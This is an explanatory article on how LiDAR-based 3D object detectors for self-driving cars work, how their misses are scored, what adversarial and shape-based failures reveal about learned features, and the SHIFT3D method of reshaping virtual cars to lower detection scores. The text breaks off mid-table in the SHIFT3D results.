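# What the failures of 3D object detectors reveal about what they have learned

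## How 3D detectors work and how their failures are measured

A 3D object detector is a trained neural network that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a detection score from 0 to 1, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. A self-driving car's planner uses this list to decide how the car should move. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) point out in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that the planner will not brake for a pedestrian missing from the list.

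Some of the misses by 3D detectors look far from random. If a detector keeps missing cars of one shape, on different streets and from different angles, the misses may reveal something about what it has learned. In *SHIFT3D*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reshape virtual cars until a detector misses them, and describe the results as "interpretable failure modes". They may be, but a detector can also miss a car because few laser beams reached it, and a strict scoring rule can count a detected car as missed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how detectors work and how they are scored.

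### From laser pulse to box

Most detectors in this field use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to reach a surface and return. The sensor spins on the vehicle's roof and fires a stack of beams. Each echo's direction and distance determine a point in space, and one full turn produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Each point also includes the strength of its echo. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) reports roughly 30,000 points per scan for a 32-beam scanner and 180,000 for a 64-beam one.

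A point cloud is an unordered list of points scattered through mostly empty space, but image-processing networks take a filled grid as input. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) converts the cloud into a grid by dividing the ground into squares 16 centimetres on a side and treating everything above each square as one vertical column, or pillar. About 97% of the columns are empty. For each point in an occupied column, the network receives nine numbers: the point's coordinates, its echo strength, its offset from the average of the column's points and its offset from the column's centre. A small learned layer turns these into 64 features. For each feature, the network keeps the largest value among the column's points, so 64 numbers represent the whole column, however many points it holds.

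These lists, laid out on the ground grid, form a bird's-eye-view map, something like an aerial photograph with 64 colour channels. The remaining steps are ordinary image processing. A convolutional network, called the "backbone", combines each cell with its neighbours at several scales and produces a new map with richer features.

The last stage, the detection head, turns that map into boxes. In PointPillars, it corrects template boxes called anchors. The car anchor is 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 long and 1.5 high, and the head places it across the map in two orientations. For each placement, it computes a score and corrections to position, size and heading. Several placements usually fit the same car, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily.

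*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) uses nearly the same anchor as PointPillars, with dimensions taken from the average of all labelled cars in its training data. The head therefore predicts each car's box by how it differs from an average car. In training, PointPillars counts an anchor as a positive example if it overlaps a real car by at least 0.6 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit). If no anchor overlaps the car that much, the best match counts instead. A limousine six metres long and two metres wide can overlap the anchor by at most 0.52, so it supplies only one positive example, while an average car may supply several.

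### Other designs

Instead of pillars, voxel-based detectors divide the space into small boxes in all three dimensions. *VoxelNet* (2017) made this approach fully trainable, but it was slow because most of its computation processed empty space. SECOND skips the empty voxels and compresses the height dimension step by step until a bird's-eye-view map remains.

Point-based detectors don't use a grid. *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) computes features for every point, classifies each one as object or background, and generates a proposed box from each object point. A second stage refines the proposals. The argument for this design is that sorting points into grid cells loses information.

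Transformer detectors change how the parts of a scan influence one another. *Embracing Single Stride 3D Object Detector with Sparse Transformer* (Fan, Pang and colleagues, 2021) presents SST, which treats each occupied pillar or voxel as a token. SST mixes the tokens within each 3.84-metre-square region using attention, a learned weighting of tokens against each other. It then shifts the regions by half their width and repeats the step, so that an object on a border is processed whole. Other transformer detectors keep a conventional backbone and put the transformer in the head.

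CenterPoint, the detector of Yin and colleagues, also differs in its head, which uses no anchors. The head produces a heat map for each class, with a peak at each predicted object centre, and reads the size, height and heading from the features at that peak. LiDAR returns points only from surfaces, usually on the near side, so the centre of a car is often an empty cell, and the features there come from neighbouring cells. Fan and colleagues had the same problem and added two convolutional layers to fill the empty cells.

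Camera-based detectors have a harder problem because an image does not record distances. *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026) lists some ways around this: building on 2D boxes, assuming that objects stand on a flat ground plane, or working from an object's keypoints. *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes other camera methods that first estimate depth from the image and then run a LiDAR-style detector on the result.

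Deniz and Koçyiğit measured how much accuracy a detector loses when it infers distance from images instead of using LiDAR. They used the same 2D detections with both sources of geometry. Their system scored 0.183 on the standard nuScenes measure (mAP, explained below) with distances that a network predicted from the images, and 0.298 with real LiDAR points. The two versions also fit their boxes differently, so the gap is not due only to the source of the distances.

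### Why some cars return few points

A scanner's beams leave at fixed angles and spread apart as they travel. A car twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall to the scanner, so about a quarter as many beams hit it. The 32-beam scanner that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) used for *nuScenes*, a public driving dataset, covers 40 degrees from top to bottom. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are more than a metre apart at 50 metres, and only one or two of them hit a car 1.5 metres tall. Objects in the dataset contain up to 12,000 points at 3 metres and up to about 100 at 80 metres.

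A lidar beam stops at the first solid surface it hits. A car behind a van therefore returns fewer points, because only the beams that pass over or beside the van can reach it. For the same reason, no car returns points from its far side, however close it is.

Many labeled objects have very few sensor points. The nuScenes annotators drew boxes around any object with at least one LiDAR or radar point, and the harder of the two difficulty levels in the Waymo Open Dataset includes objects with a single LiDAR point. When a detector misses one of these objects, the miss is little evidence of what it has learned about cars.

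### Deciding what counts as a miss

Most of the research uses three public datasets. The point counts below come from a comparison in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the Waymo data. KITTI's size comes from its official page, *Object Detection Evaluation*.

| Dataset | Contents | Average points per scan | Match for a car |
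|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans; Karlsruhe | 120,000 | IoU of 0.7 |
| nuScenes (2019) | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds; Boston and Singapore | 34,000 | centres within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m |
| Waymo Open (2019) | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds; San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 177,000 | IoU of 0.7 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. If a predicted box is exactly the right size for a four-metre car but sits 0.8 metres too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3.2 metres of length and together cover 4.8, so the IoU is 0.67. That is too low for KITTI or Waymo, which count the car as missed, although the box would be accurate enough for a driver. nuScenes scores a detector at four distance limits and averages the results, and the same box passes three of them.

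Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance partly because the predicted box for a small object, such as a pedestrian, can be slightly out of place and have no overlap with the true box. They also wanted to measure camera-based detectors fairly. According to *Monocular 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting Trained End-to-End Using Intersection-over-Union Loss* (2019), a depth error of one percent is often enough for a camera-based detector to fail the 0.7 IoU test even when everything else is perfect. At 30 metres, for example, a one percent error is 30 centimetres, which lowers the IoU to 0.68 for a car 1.6 metres wide and side-on to the camera.

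Chen and colleagues use a much looser rule for their reshaped cars, counting any box whose centre lies within five metres of the car as a detection. A miss under this rule is more informative than a miss on KITTI because it cannot come from a slightly misplaced box. However, a box on a neighbouring parked car can, in principle, count as a detection.

### Recall, precision and the score threshold

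A detector produces many boxes with low scores, so its user has to pick a threshold and ignore the boxes that score below it. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds with the boxes kept. Precision is the share of those boxes that match a real object. Raising the threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision.

Average precision, AP, summarises the whole trade-off. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, Sun and colleagues define it as

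$$AP = 100\int_0^1 \max\{p(r') : r' \ge r\}\,dr$$

which is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing out its dips. KITTI approximates the integral by averaging over 40 values of recall. Until October 2019 it used 11, one of them zero, so that a single correct box with a high score could earn a detector one eleventh of full marks. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) exposed the flaw and proposed the present rule. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP.

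*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP on nuScenes of 35.9 for PointPillars, 58.0 for CenterPoint and 70.5 for FocalFormer3D, a recent voxel detector with a transformer head. It also criticizes studies of adversarial robustness for mostly testing older models. The gap between the models studied and the newest ones is growing, as *STELLAR* (2026) trains detectors of up to 500 million parameters on more than 50 million driving examples.

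AP combines missed objects and false alarms in one number, so it is poorly suited to experiments that put one altered car into a scan to test only whether the detector finds it. Chen and colleagues therefore plot recall alone against the score threshold, from 0 to 1, and report the area under this threshold-recall curve (AUC).

Suppose a test has five cars, and the best matching boxes score 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, while the fifth car gets no box. At any threshold below 0.5 the detector finds four of the five, a recall of 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.7 recall is 0.6, between 0.7 and 0.9 it is 0.4, and above that it is zero. The area is

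$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

This is also the average of the five scores, counting the missing box as zero, and the equality holds for any set of scores. The AUC therefore measures average confidence, and it can fall without the detector missing more cars. A detector that gave all five cars a score of 0.6 would have the same AUC of 0.60. It would find every car at a threshold of 0.55, where the first detector finds three, but none at a threshold of 0.65. Which detector is safer depends on the threshold, which the AUC does not take into account.

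### Errors that form a pattern

A systematic failure is an error that recurs across scenes whenever the input has some describable property, such as a low roof or a position close to a hedge. One missed car in one scan isn't enough to show this, because the error may vanish when the vehicle carrying the sensor moves forward a metre and the beams land elsewhere. A researcher needs to test many scenes and compare cars that have the property with cars that lack it but are at similar distances and return similar numbers of points. Otherwise, a detector that seems to miss cars because they are low may be missing them only because they return fewer points.

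An imperceptible adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, found by searching, that makes the detector fail but is too small for a person to notice. The failure can happen every time, yet it offers no property that a person could describe. Chen and colleagues distinguish their reshaped cars from this kind of attack because the change in shape is visible. This makes the failures easier to describe, but it does not by itself establish that the detector failed because of the part a person notices, since reshaping a car moves many of its points at once.

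### Representation and read-out

Claims about what a detector has learned are usually about its representation, the internal features it computes from the input and uses to produce its output. In the detectors above, the representation is mainly the bird's-eye-view map at the end of the backbone. The read-out is the last stage, which starts with the detection head and turns features into boxes and scores. The boundary between the two is partly a convention, because CenterPoint's head has several learned layers of its own, and its optional second stage collects more features from the map at the sides of each proposed box.

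The cause of a missed car can lie in the feature map or in the head. The map may contain nothing that distinguishes the car from a hedge. Or the map may contain plenty of information to distinguish them, but the head still gives the car a low score, for instance because few cars of that size served as positive examples in training. In the two-stage version of CenterPoint, the final score is the geometric mean of a class score and a score for how well the box is likely to fit, so an object that the network has classified correctly can still score low because its box fits badly.

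A detector's design can also cause failures, apart from anything the network learned. Fan and colleagues trained versions of PointPillars that differed only in how far the backbone shrinks the map. Keeping more resolution raised AP from 60.9 to 65.1 for pedestrians and from 47.5 to 53.0 for cyclists. The training data were the same, so some of the standard version's errors on small objects evidently came from its coarse map.

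Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to "Representation Fragility", arguing that the networks memorise particular shapes and typical point densities. However, they infer this from the pattern of failures. Their five criteria concern the points that go into a detector and the boxes and scores that come out, not the map in between, which the study uses as a target for one of its attacks.

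## When a failure is evidence about what was learned

In *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (2021), Shen, Ren and colleagues reason from a network's failures to its features, as Chandorkar and colleagues do. They studied networks that classify the point cloud of a single object, such as a bed or an earphone. They divided each cloud into regions, estimated how much each region contributed to the score of the correct class, and rotated the object by up to 45 degrees around each axis. The contributions changed far more when they rotated the object than when they moved or rescaled it, and they count this among the networks' "representation problems". But their measure uses only the output score, which depends on the read-out as well as the features. They have a better argument about one network, PointNet, which encodes each point separately. This design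 alone explains why it fails to model the local shape of a surface.

Researchers usually start by observing that a detector misses inputs with some property P, such as a low roof, more often than similar inputs without it. They conclude that the detector represents inputs with P poorly, so that the features it computes from a low car, for example, differ too little from those it computes from a hedge or a wall. That may be correct, but several other causes can produce the same misses.

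| Rival cause | How it could make a detector miss low cars | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information in the input | Fewer beams hit a low car | Compare low and tall cars with equally many points, similarly spread |
| Read-out or threshold | The features are good, but the score comes out too low | Try every threshold; freeze the features and refit the read-out |
| Simulation artefact | The virtual car returns points in a pattern that no real scanner produces | Insert unaltered cars in the same way; test real low cars |
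| Bias in the search or shape generator | The generator makes low cars easily, so the search returns them although other shapes fail as often | Make random changes of equal size; use a second generator; test low cars that the search did not pick |
| Object no longer in the class | The shape is so flat that it has stopped being a car | Ask people who do not know the scores to label the shapes |

Chen and colleagues used several of these controls for their reshaped cars. They rejected any placement that left fewer than 300 points on the car, so none of their misses comes from a car with very few points. This minimum does not make the point counts equal, so an original car with 900 points and a reshaped one with 400 would both pass. Their threshold-recall curves show that an unlucky choice of threshold did not cause the misses, but the read-out could still be at fault.

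The unaltered cars were inserted into the scans by the same method as the reshaped ones, so an artefact common to all inserted cars cannot explain why the reshaped ones score lower, but one that depends on shape could. In the simulation, every beam that hits the car returns a point, whatever the material. The simulation also uses only beams that returned a point in the original scan, so any part of the car against open sky gets no points. Real cars of similar shape are a better control, and Chen and colleagues looked for some in the Waymo data.

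To check the search, they compared each reshaped car with a random shape whose latent code was equally far from the original car's. The latent code is the list of 256 numbers from which the generator builds a shape. The comparison shows that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. It does not single out one visible part, because a change to the code can alter the roof, bonnet and corners together. The main text does not report asking people to label the shapes or refitting the read-out alone.

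### Two detectors with the same failures

A small invented example shows why the refit matters. Detectors A and B both score a car of height h metres as

$$s(h) = \sigma\big(6(h - 1.3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Detector A computes only a car's height. Detector B computes height and length, but its read-out gives length a weight of zero. Both give a car 1.5 metres high a score of 0.77 and a car 1.1 metres high a score of 0.23. At a threshold of 0.5, both find every car above 1.3 metres and miss every car below that height.

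This matches a definition that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They describe a classifier as a set of features F, a weight for each feature and a constant b, with the decision given by the sign of

$$b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f\, f(x)$$

A and B have different sets F, yet the sum is the same for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. A white-box search can't distinguish them either, because detectors that compute the same function have the same gradient. For a car 1.3 metres high, both scores rise at a rate of 1.5 per metre of height and don't change with length.

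Now suppose a researcher freezes the features and refits each read-out on examples that include low sports cars (1.1 metres high, 4.5 long) and bushes (1.1 metres high, 1 long). B's new read-out could be

$$\sigma\big(6(h - 1.3) + 2(l - 3)\big)$$

where l is length. The sports car now scores 0.86 and the bush 0.01, so the refit has repaired B. In A, the sports car and the bush look identical to the read-out. Moving the midpoint down from 1.3 metres to 1.0 raises the sports car's score to 0.65, but the bush then scores 0.65 too. The bushes are essential to this test. Without low objects that are not cars, moving the midpoint would seem to repair A as well.

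Failures alone therefore cannot distinguish a detector that lacks a feature from one that ignores it. They do support the weaker claim that both detectors decide by height. Failures are evidence of what a detector uses, but a researcher needs access to its features to establish what it encodes. Besides refitting the read-out, the researcher can train a small model to predict length from the frozen features. The cars in that test should all be the same height, because tall cars tend to be long and A's only feature, height, would otherwise predict length fairly well.

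Real detectors are less clear-cut than A and B. Their features may encode length only weakly, or in a form that a simple read-out cannot use. A large new read-out might also compute useful features of its own, so a successful refit is the best evidence about the old features when the new read-out is no more powerful than the old one.

### Competence without performance

Detector B is an example of what Firestone (2020) calls "competence without performance" in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their hands are too clumsy to show it.

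Firestone argues that comparisons between people and neural networks often ignore such obstacles, and describes experiments that removed them. In one, researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image classifiers and searched for changes that would make the classifiers label a cat as a dog. The changes they found looked doglike to people too. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people apparently meaningless patterns that networks label with confidence, and had people choose from a fixed list of labels, as networks must. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-analysed those data and disputed how much the agreement shows, although they still found some agreement above chance.

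Because a defender of the network could always invent another obstacle to explain a failure, Firestone suggests removing the plausible ones and checking whether the network still fails. In his example, nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Neither image resolution nor the choice of labels could explain this, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference in capacity.

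The argument applies differently to tiny and large changes. Some tiny perturbations are too small to alter a single pixel on an ordinary screen, so people's failure to notice them may reflect the limits of screens and eyes more than how people process images. A lowered roof is easy to see, so that explanation doesn't apply. Other obstacles remain, including the detector's threshold, its anchors and the scan itself. A person looking at a smooth computer model of the car sees the whole surface, whereas the detector receives a few hundred points from the near side, so a fair comparison would show the person those same points.

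It makes no difference on the road whether a detector misses a car because it lacks competence or because it performs poorly, but it matters for repairing the detector. A new read-out may be enough to fix poor performance but not missing competence.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the best case for learning from failures. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data resembling the training data and fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

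The network could have passed the ordinary test in at least three ways: by classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only the changed pictures showed which rule it had used. A detector may likewise rely on height or overall size if nearly all the cars in its training data are similar in height and size. This is plausible because typical car sizes differ between countries.

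The inference is sound for the stars and moons because only their position changed. A reshaped car differs from the original in several ways at once, so a detector's failure on it may reveal a shortcut without showing which one.

Even a clean test identifies only the rule behind the decision. The network that sorts by position might also compute shape and ignore it, as B ignores length. Firestone cites the finding that many image networks classify a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant, while networks trained on pictures in which texture is no guide to the class learn to use shape. The design can evidently support shape-based decisions, but the original networks' mistakes don't show whether those networks already had the necessary features.

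Geirhos and colleagues also require a good test to have a well-defined intended answer. Unlike tiny perturbations, large shape changes can fail this requirement. A car is clearly still a car after its points have moved by a millimetre, but people could disagree about one squashed to knee height. If people agree on the label, large visible changes suit the shortcut argument because they resemble the new conditions a detector might encounter on the road.

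### Predictive patterns that people do not see

For tiny perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the failures do reveal what a network has learned, but that people would not recognise it. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y (coded as +1 or −1), and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

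A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, and a small change can reverse it.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "ship". These labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on the altered photographs and their new labels classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the classes in ordinary photographs.

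Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations could also carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features, and found that these could explain a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues replied with another version of the experiment, in which they gave all the images in each class the label of one fixed other class. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

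Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples come from quirks of a single network rather than from useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time. A new network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about the true classes and scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result, said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and took the failure to transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features.

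Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to the word "useful". They propose that a feature should count as real only if it is useful under several training methods, and argue that non-robust features fail this test. On that view, a failure may reveal as much about the training method as about the data.

The size of the change affects which kind of failure a search finds. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked how four others, trained identically from different random starts, responded to each altered image. They call an example a bug if the others barely respond. When they set the threshold at 5% of the usual distance between the two classes, measured by the change in the others' average output, bugs made up 51.4% of the examples when each pixel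 value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 10.4% at 5/255, and 0.1% at 8/255.

If point clouds follow the same trend, a change as large as a lowered roof should seldom work only because of a quirk in one network. A second test by Crawford and colleagues offers some support for this. They cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial examples. About 86% of those made to fool only the target network went back to their original label, while about 95% of ordinary ones kept the false label. The reshaped cars resemble the ordinary examples, since their scores stayed low when Chen and colleagues moved them to other places and scenes.

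When a change to the input makes a detector fail, the detector may depend on something other than what a person notices about the change, such as how the points spread over neighbouring pillars. A failure that transfers from one detector to another also does not prove that their features share a fault. If both detectors use anchors based on the average car, the shared fault may be in their read-outs instead.

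### Interference between stored features

Some recent work looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with 64 numbers can hold 64 features in directions at right angles to each other. It can hold many more if the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, with each direction of length one, reading feature j from the layer's output h gives

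$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large by activating many of them slightly. For example, twenty features, each with an overlap of 0.1 and a strength of 0.1, add 0.2 to the reading, which may be enough to reverse a close decision.

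In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks whose feature directions they could read directly. The perturbations found by a standard attack closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the training inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions.

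They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the read-out. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, so interference explains much less when the layer has as many dimensions as there are classes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image network, they could test only the effect of such training, because they had no way to change superposition and see whether attacks became easier. They also measured superposition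 there indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's features. Stevinson and colleagues more cautiously conclude that interference is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

A and B leave out the possibility of interference. A detector could encode length and use it, but still miss a car because other features distort the reading. Calling its representation "deficient in respect of length" would then be misleading, since the failure comes from the features that share space with length. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that, in their linear model, two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best attacks, so even a complete list of those attacks would not reveal which of the two arrangements a network has.

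Neither study tested a 3D detector, and the account fits tiny perturbations better than visible changes of shape. The attacks work by activating features in combinations that natural inputs don't produce. A generator trained on cars limits the search to carlike shapes, which makes such combinations harder to reach, although a long search might still find some. If a detector also misses real low cars in ordinary scans, a rule based on height or a shortage of low cars in the training data is a more likely explanation than interference.

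## SHIFT3D: reshaping and moving cars until the detector misses them

Companies usually learn about a detector's weaknesses by collecting and labelling scans on which it failed. Chen and colleagues at the self-driving company Cruise developed SHIFT3D to find weaknesses before they cause failures on the road. The method inserts a virtual car into a real LiDAR scan and changes the car in small steps that lower its detection score. One version changes the car's shape, and the other its position and angle. In the paper's opening example, a sports car's score falls from 0.91 to 0.04.

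Some earlier searches moved the corners of a surface mesh freely, which can produce shapes that don't look like vehicles. SHIFT3D instead changes the input to a generative model of cars, so it only tries shapes that the model can produce. This means it can't find failures that depend on other shapes.

### A car as 256 numbers

The generator is a type of network that Park, Florence and colleagues introduced in *DeepSDF* (2019). It describes a shape by a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the shape's surface, with a minus sign for points inside. For a sphere of radius r around a centre c, the function is |x − c| − r, so a point 0.2 metres outside the sphere has the value 0.2. No such formula exists for a car, but a network can learn to approximate the function. The network takes a point x and a car's latent code z, and outputs a signed distance g(z, x). The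 car's surface is the set of points where g is zero.

To train the network, Park and colleagues sampled 500,000 points around each 3D model, most of them near its surface, and computed their true distances. They gave each model its own code, which began as small random numbers, and adjusted the codes and the network's weights together. If s_ij is the true distance for point j of model i, the training minimises

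$$\sum_i \Big( \sum_j \big|g(z_i, x_{ij}) - s_{ij}\big| + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|z_i\|^2 \Big)$$

except that it cuts off large distances so that the network concentrates on the region near the surface. The last term pulls all the codes towards zero, which keeps them close together. Codes between those of two training shapes then tend to produce plausible intermediate shapes. A search by small steps needs this, because otherwise a slight change to a car's code could produce a meaningless object.

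Chen and colleagues trained such a network on the cars in ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. They chose five cars to start from (a coupe, a sports car, an SUV, a convertible and a beach wagon) and scaled each by hand to a realistic size.

### Placing the car in a real scan

A real scan records only points, so Chen and colleagues have to work out which beams would have hit a car that was not there. They reconstruct each beam as a straight line from the sensor to a point in the scan, and evaluate g along it at intervals of at most 10 centimetres. If every value is positive, the beam misses the car and the point stays where it was. If a value is negative, the beam has entered the car. They then halve the last interval thirty times to locate the surface, and move the point there.

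This procedure produces realistic shadows because the points that were behind the car have moved onto it. If a beam originally ended at a bush in front of the car, its point stays on the bush, so the bush hides part of the car as it would in reality. The car must also touch the ground and not overlap anything else in the scan.

### The score that the search lowers

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car, so lowering the score of the best box may simply leave another in its place. The search therefore minimises a loss that covers all of them:

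$$L_{adv} = \sum_i -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y_i)\,\log(1 - p_i)$$

Here y* is the car's true box, and y_i and p_i are the position and score of the detector's i-th box. A box with a score of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss if its IoU is 0.8, but only 0.23 if its IoU is 0.1. The search differentiates the scores and treats the overlaps as fixed, so its updates are aimed at lowering the detector's confidence rather than shifting its boxes.

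A low AUC is harder to achieve than a low loss because the five-metre rule also counts boxes that don't overlap the car as hits, and the loss doesn't penalise those boxes.

For the shape search, the full loss also includes a penalty for leaving the original code z₀:

$$L(z) = L_{adv}(z) + \lambda\,\|z - z_0\|^2$$

The weight λ was 10 for the coupe and sports car and 1 for the other three. Chen and colleagues mention that a distance of 0.01 is about 5% of the average move, so the average is roughly 0.2. The penalty for a move of that length is 0.04 when λ is 1 and 0.4 when λ is 10. The smaller penalty is slight compared with the 1.84 that one confident, well-placed box contributes. The penalty also measures distance between codes, and two equally long moves can change a car's appearance by very different amounts.

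The pose search keeps the code fixed and changes only the car's three coordinates and three angles. The car can move up to four metres across the ground and turn to any heading, but it can tilt by at most 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. Each search takes 40 steps and keeps the lowest-loss pose that satisfies the rules on overlap and ground contact.

### How a change in shape moves a point

The search is white-box, meaning it uses the detector's gradients, which give the change in loss that would result from moving a point slightly. The search must also account for how the points move when the code changes. This is calculated by implicit differentiation, because differentiating the halving procedure that located the points would not provide it.

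A point on the car has the position x = s + ke, where s is the sensor's position, e is the beam's direction (a vector of length one) and k is the measured range. Since the point lies on the surface, g(z, s + ke) = 0. When z changes slightly, k has to change too, to keep the equation true:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\,dz + (e \cdot \nabla_x g)\,dk = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dk}{dz} = -\frac{\partial g/\partial z}{e \cdot \nabla_x g}$$

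A sphere makes this concrete, with its radius r in place of the code. Here ∂g/∂r = −1, and the gradient of g with respect to x is the surface normal n, a vector of length one pointing outwards. The formula reduces to

$$\frac{dk}{dr} = \frac{1}{e \cdot n}$$

A head-on beam travels directly against the normal, so e · n = −1 and the rate is −1. If the sphere's radius grows by one centimetre, the measured range shrinks by one centimetre. For a beam that hits the surface at a slant, with e · n = −0.5, the rate is −2.

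Direct geometry confirms the second result. A beam aimed to pass 0.866 metres from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 metre hits the surface 0.5 metres before the point on its path closest to the centre. If the radius grows to 1.01 metres, the beam hits 0.52 metres before that point, so one centimetre of growth shortens the range by about two centimetres.

To get the gradient for the whole car, the search multiplies each point's rate by the effect on the loss of moving that point along its beam, and adds up the results:

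$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{car}} \left(e_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{dk_i}{dz}$$

Suppose moving either of the sphere's two points one metre farther from the sensor would raise the loss by 0.3. The head-on beam then contributes −0.3 to the gradient for r, and the slanted beam −0.6.

The same effect is much larger on surfaces that beams only graze. If a beam meets a flat roof at five degrees, e · n is about −0.087 and the rate is −11.5, so raising the roof by one centimetre brings the point where the beam lands more than 11 centimetres closer to the sensor. The simulation is correct here, because points on a real roof would move in the same way. But the effect could steer the search towards roofs, bonnets and windscreens, where small changes in shape move points a long way.

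The gradient also leaves out beams that start or stop hitting the car, because it covers only the points already on the surface. Points gained or lost show up only when the search renders the car again after each step. The search therefore cannot directly optimize for fewer points, although lowering a roof may still reduce their number.

### How far the scores fell

Chen and colleagues inserted each of the five cars into 500 scenes from the Waymo validation set, at a random heading and 15 to 50 metres from the sensor. They deliberately didn't make the cars obey traffic rules, because they were interested in rare conditions as well as common ones. A car could stand sideways across a lane, for example.

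SHIFT3D ran separate searches on PointPillars and on SST, the transformer detector, both trained on Waymo scans without echo strength. The table gives PointPillars' AUC, which equals its average detection score, on the cars from both sets of searches.

| Car given to PointPillars | Coupe | Sports car | SUV | Convertible | Beach wagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
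| Random shape | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.625 | 0.746 |
| Shape found with PointPillars | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.469 | 0.390 | 0.514 |
| Shape found with SST | 0.559 | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.461 | 0.623 |
| Random pose | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| Pose found with PointPillars | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.489 | 0.648 |
| Pose found with SST | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.659 | 0.601 | 0.739 |

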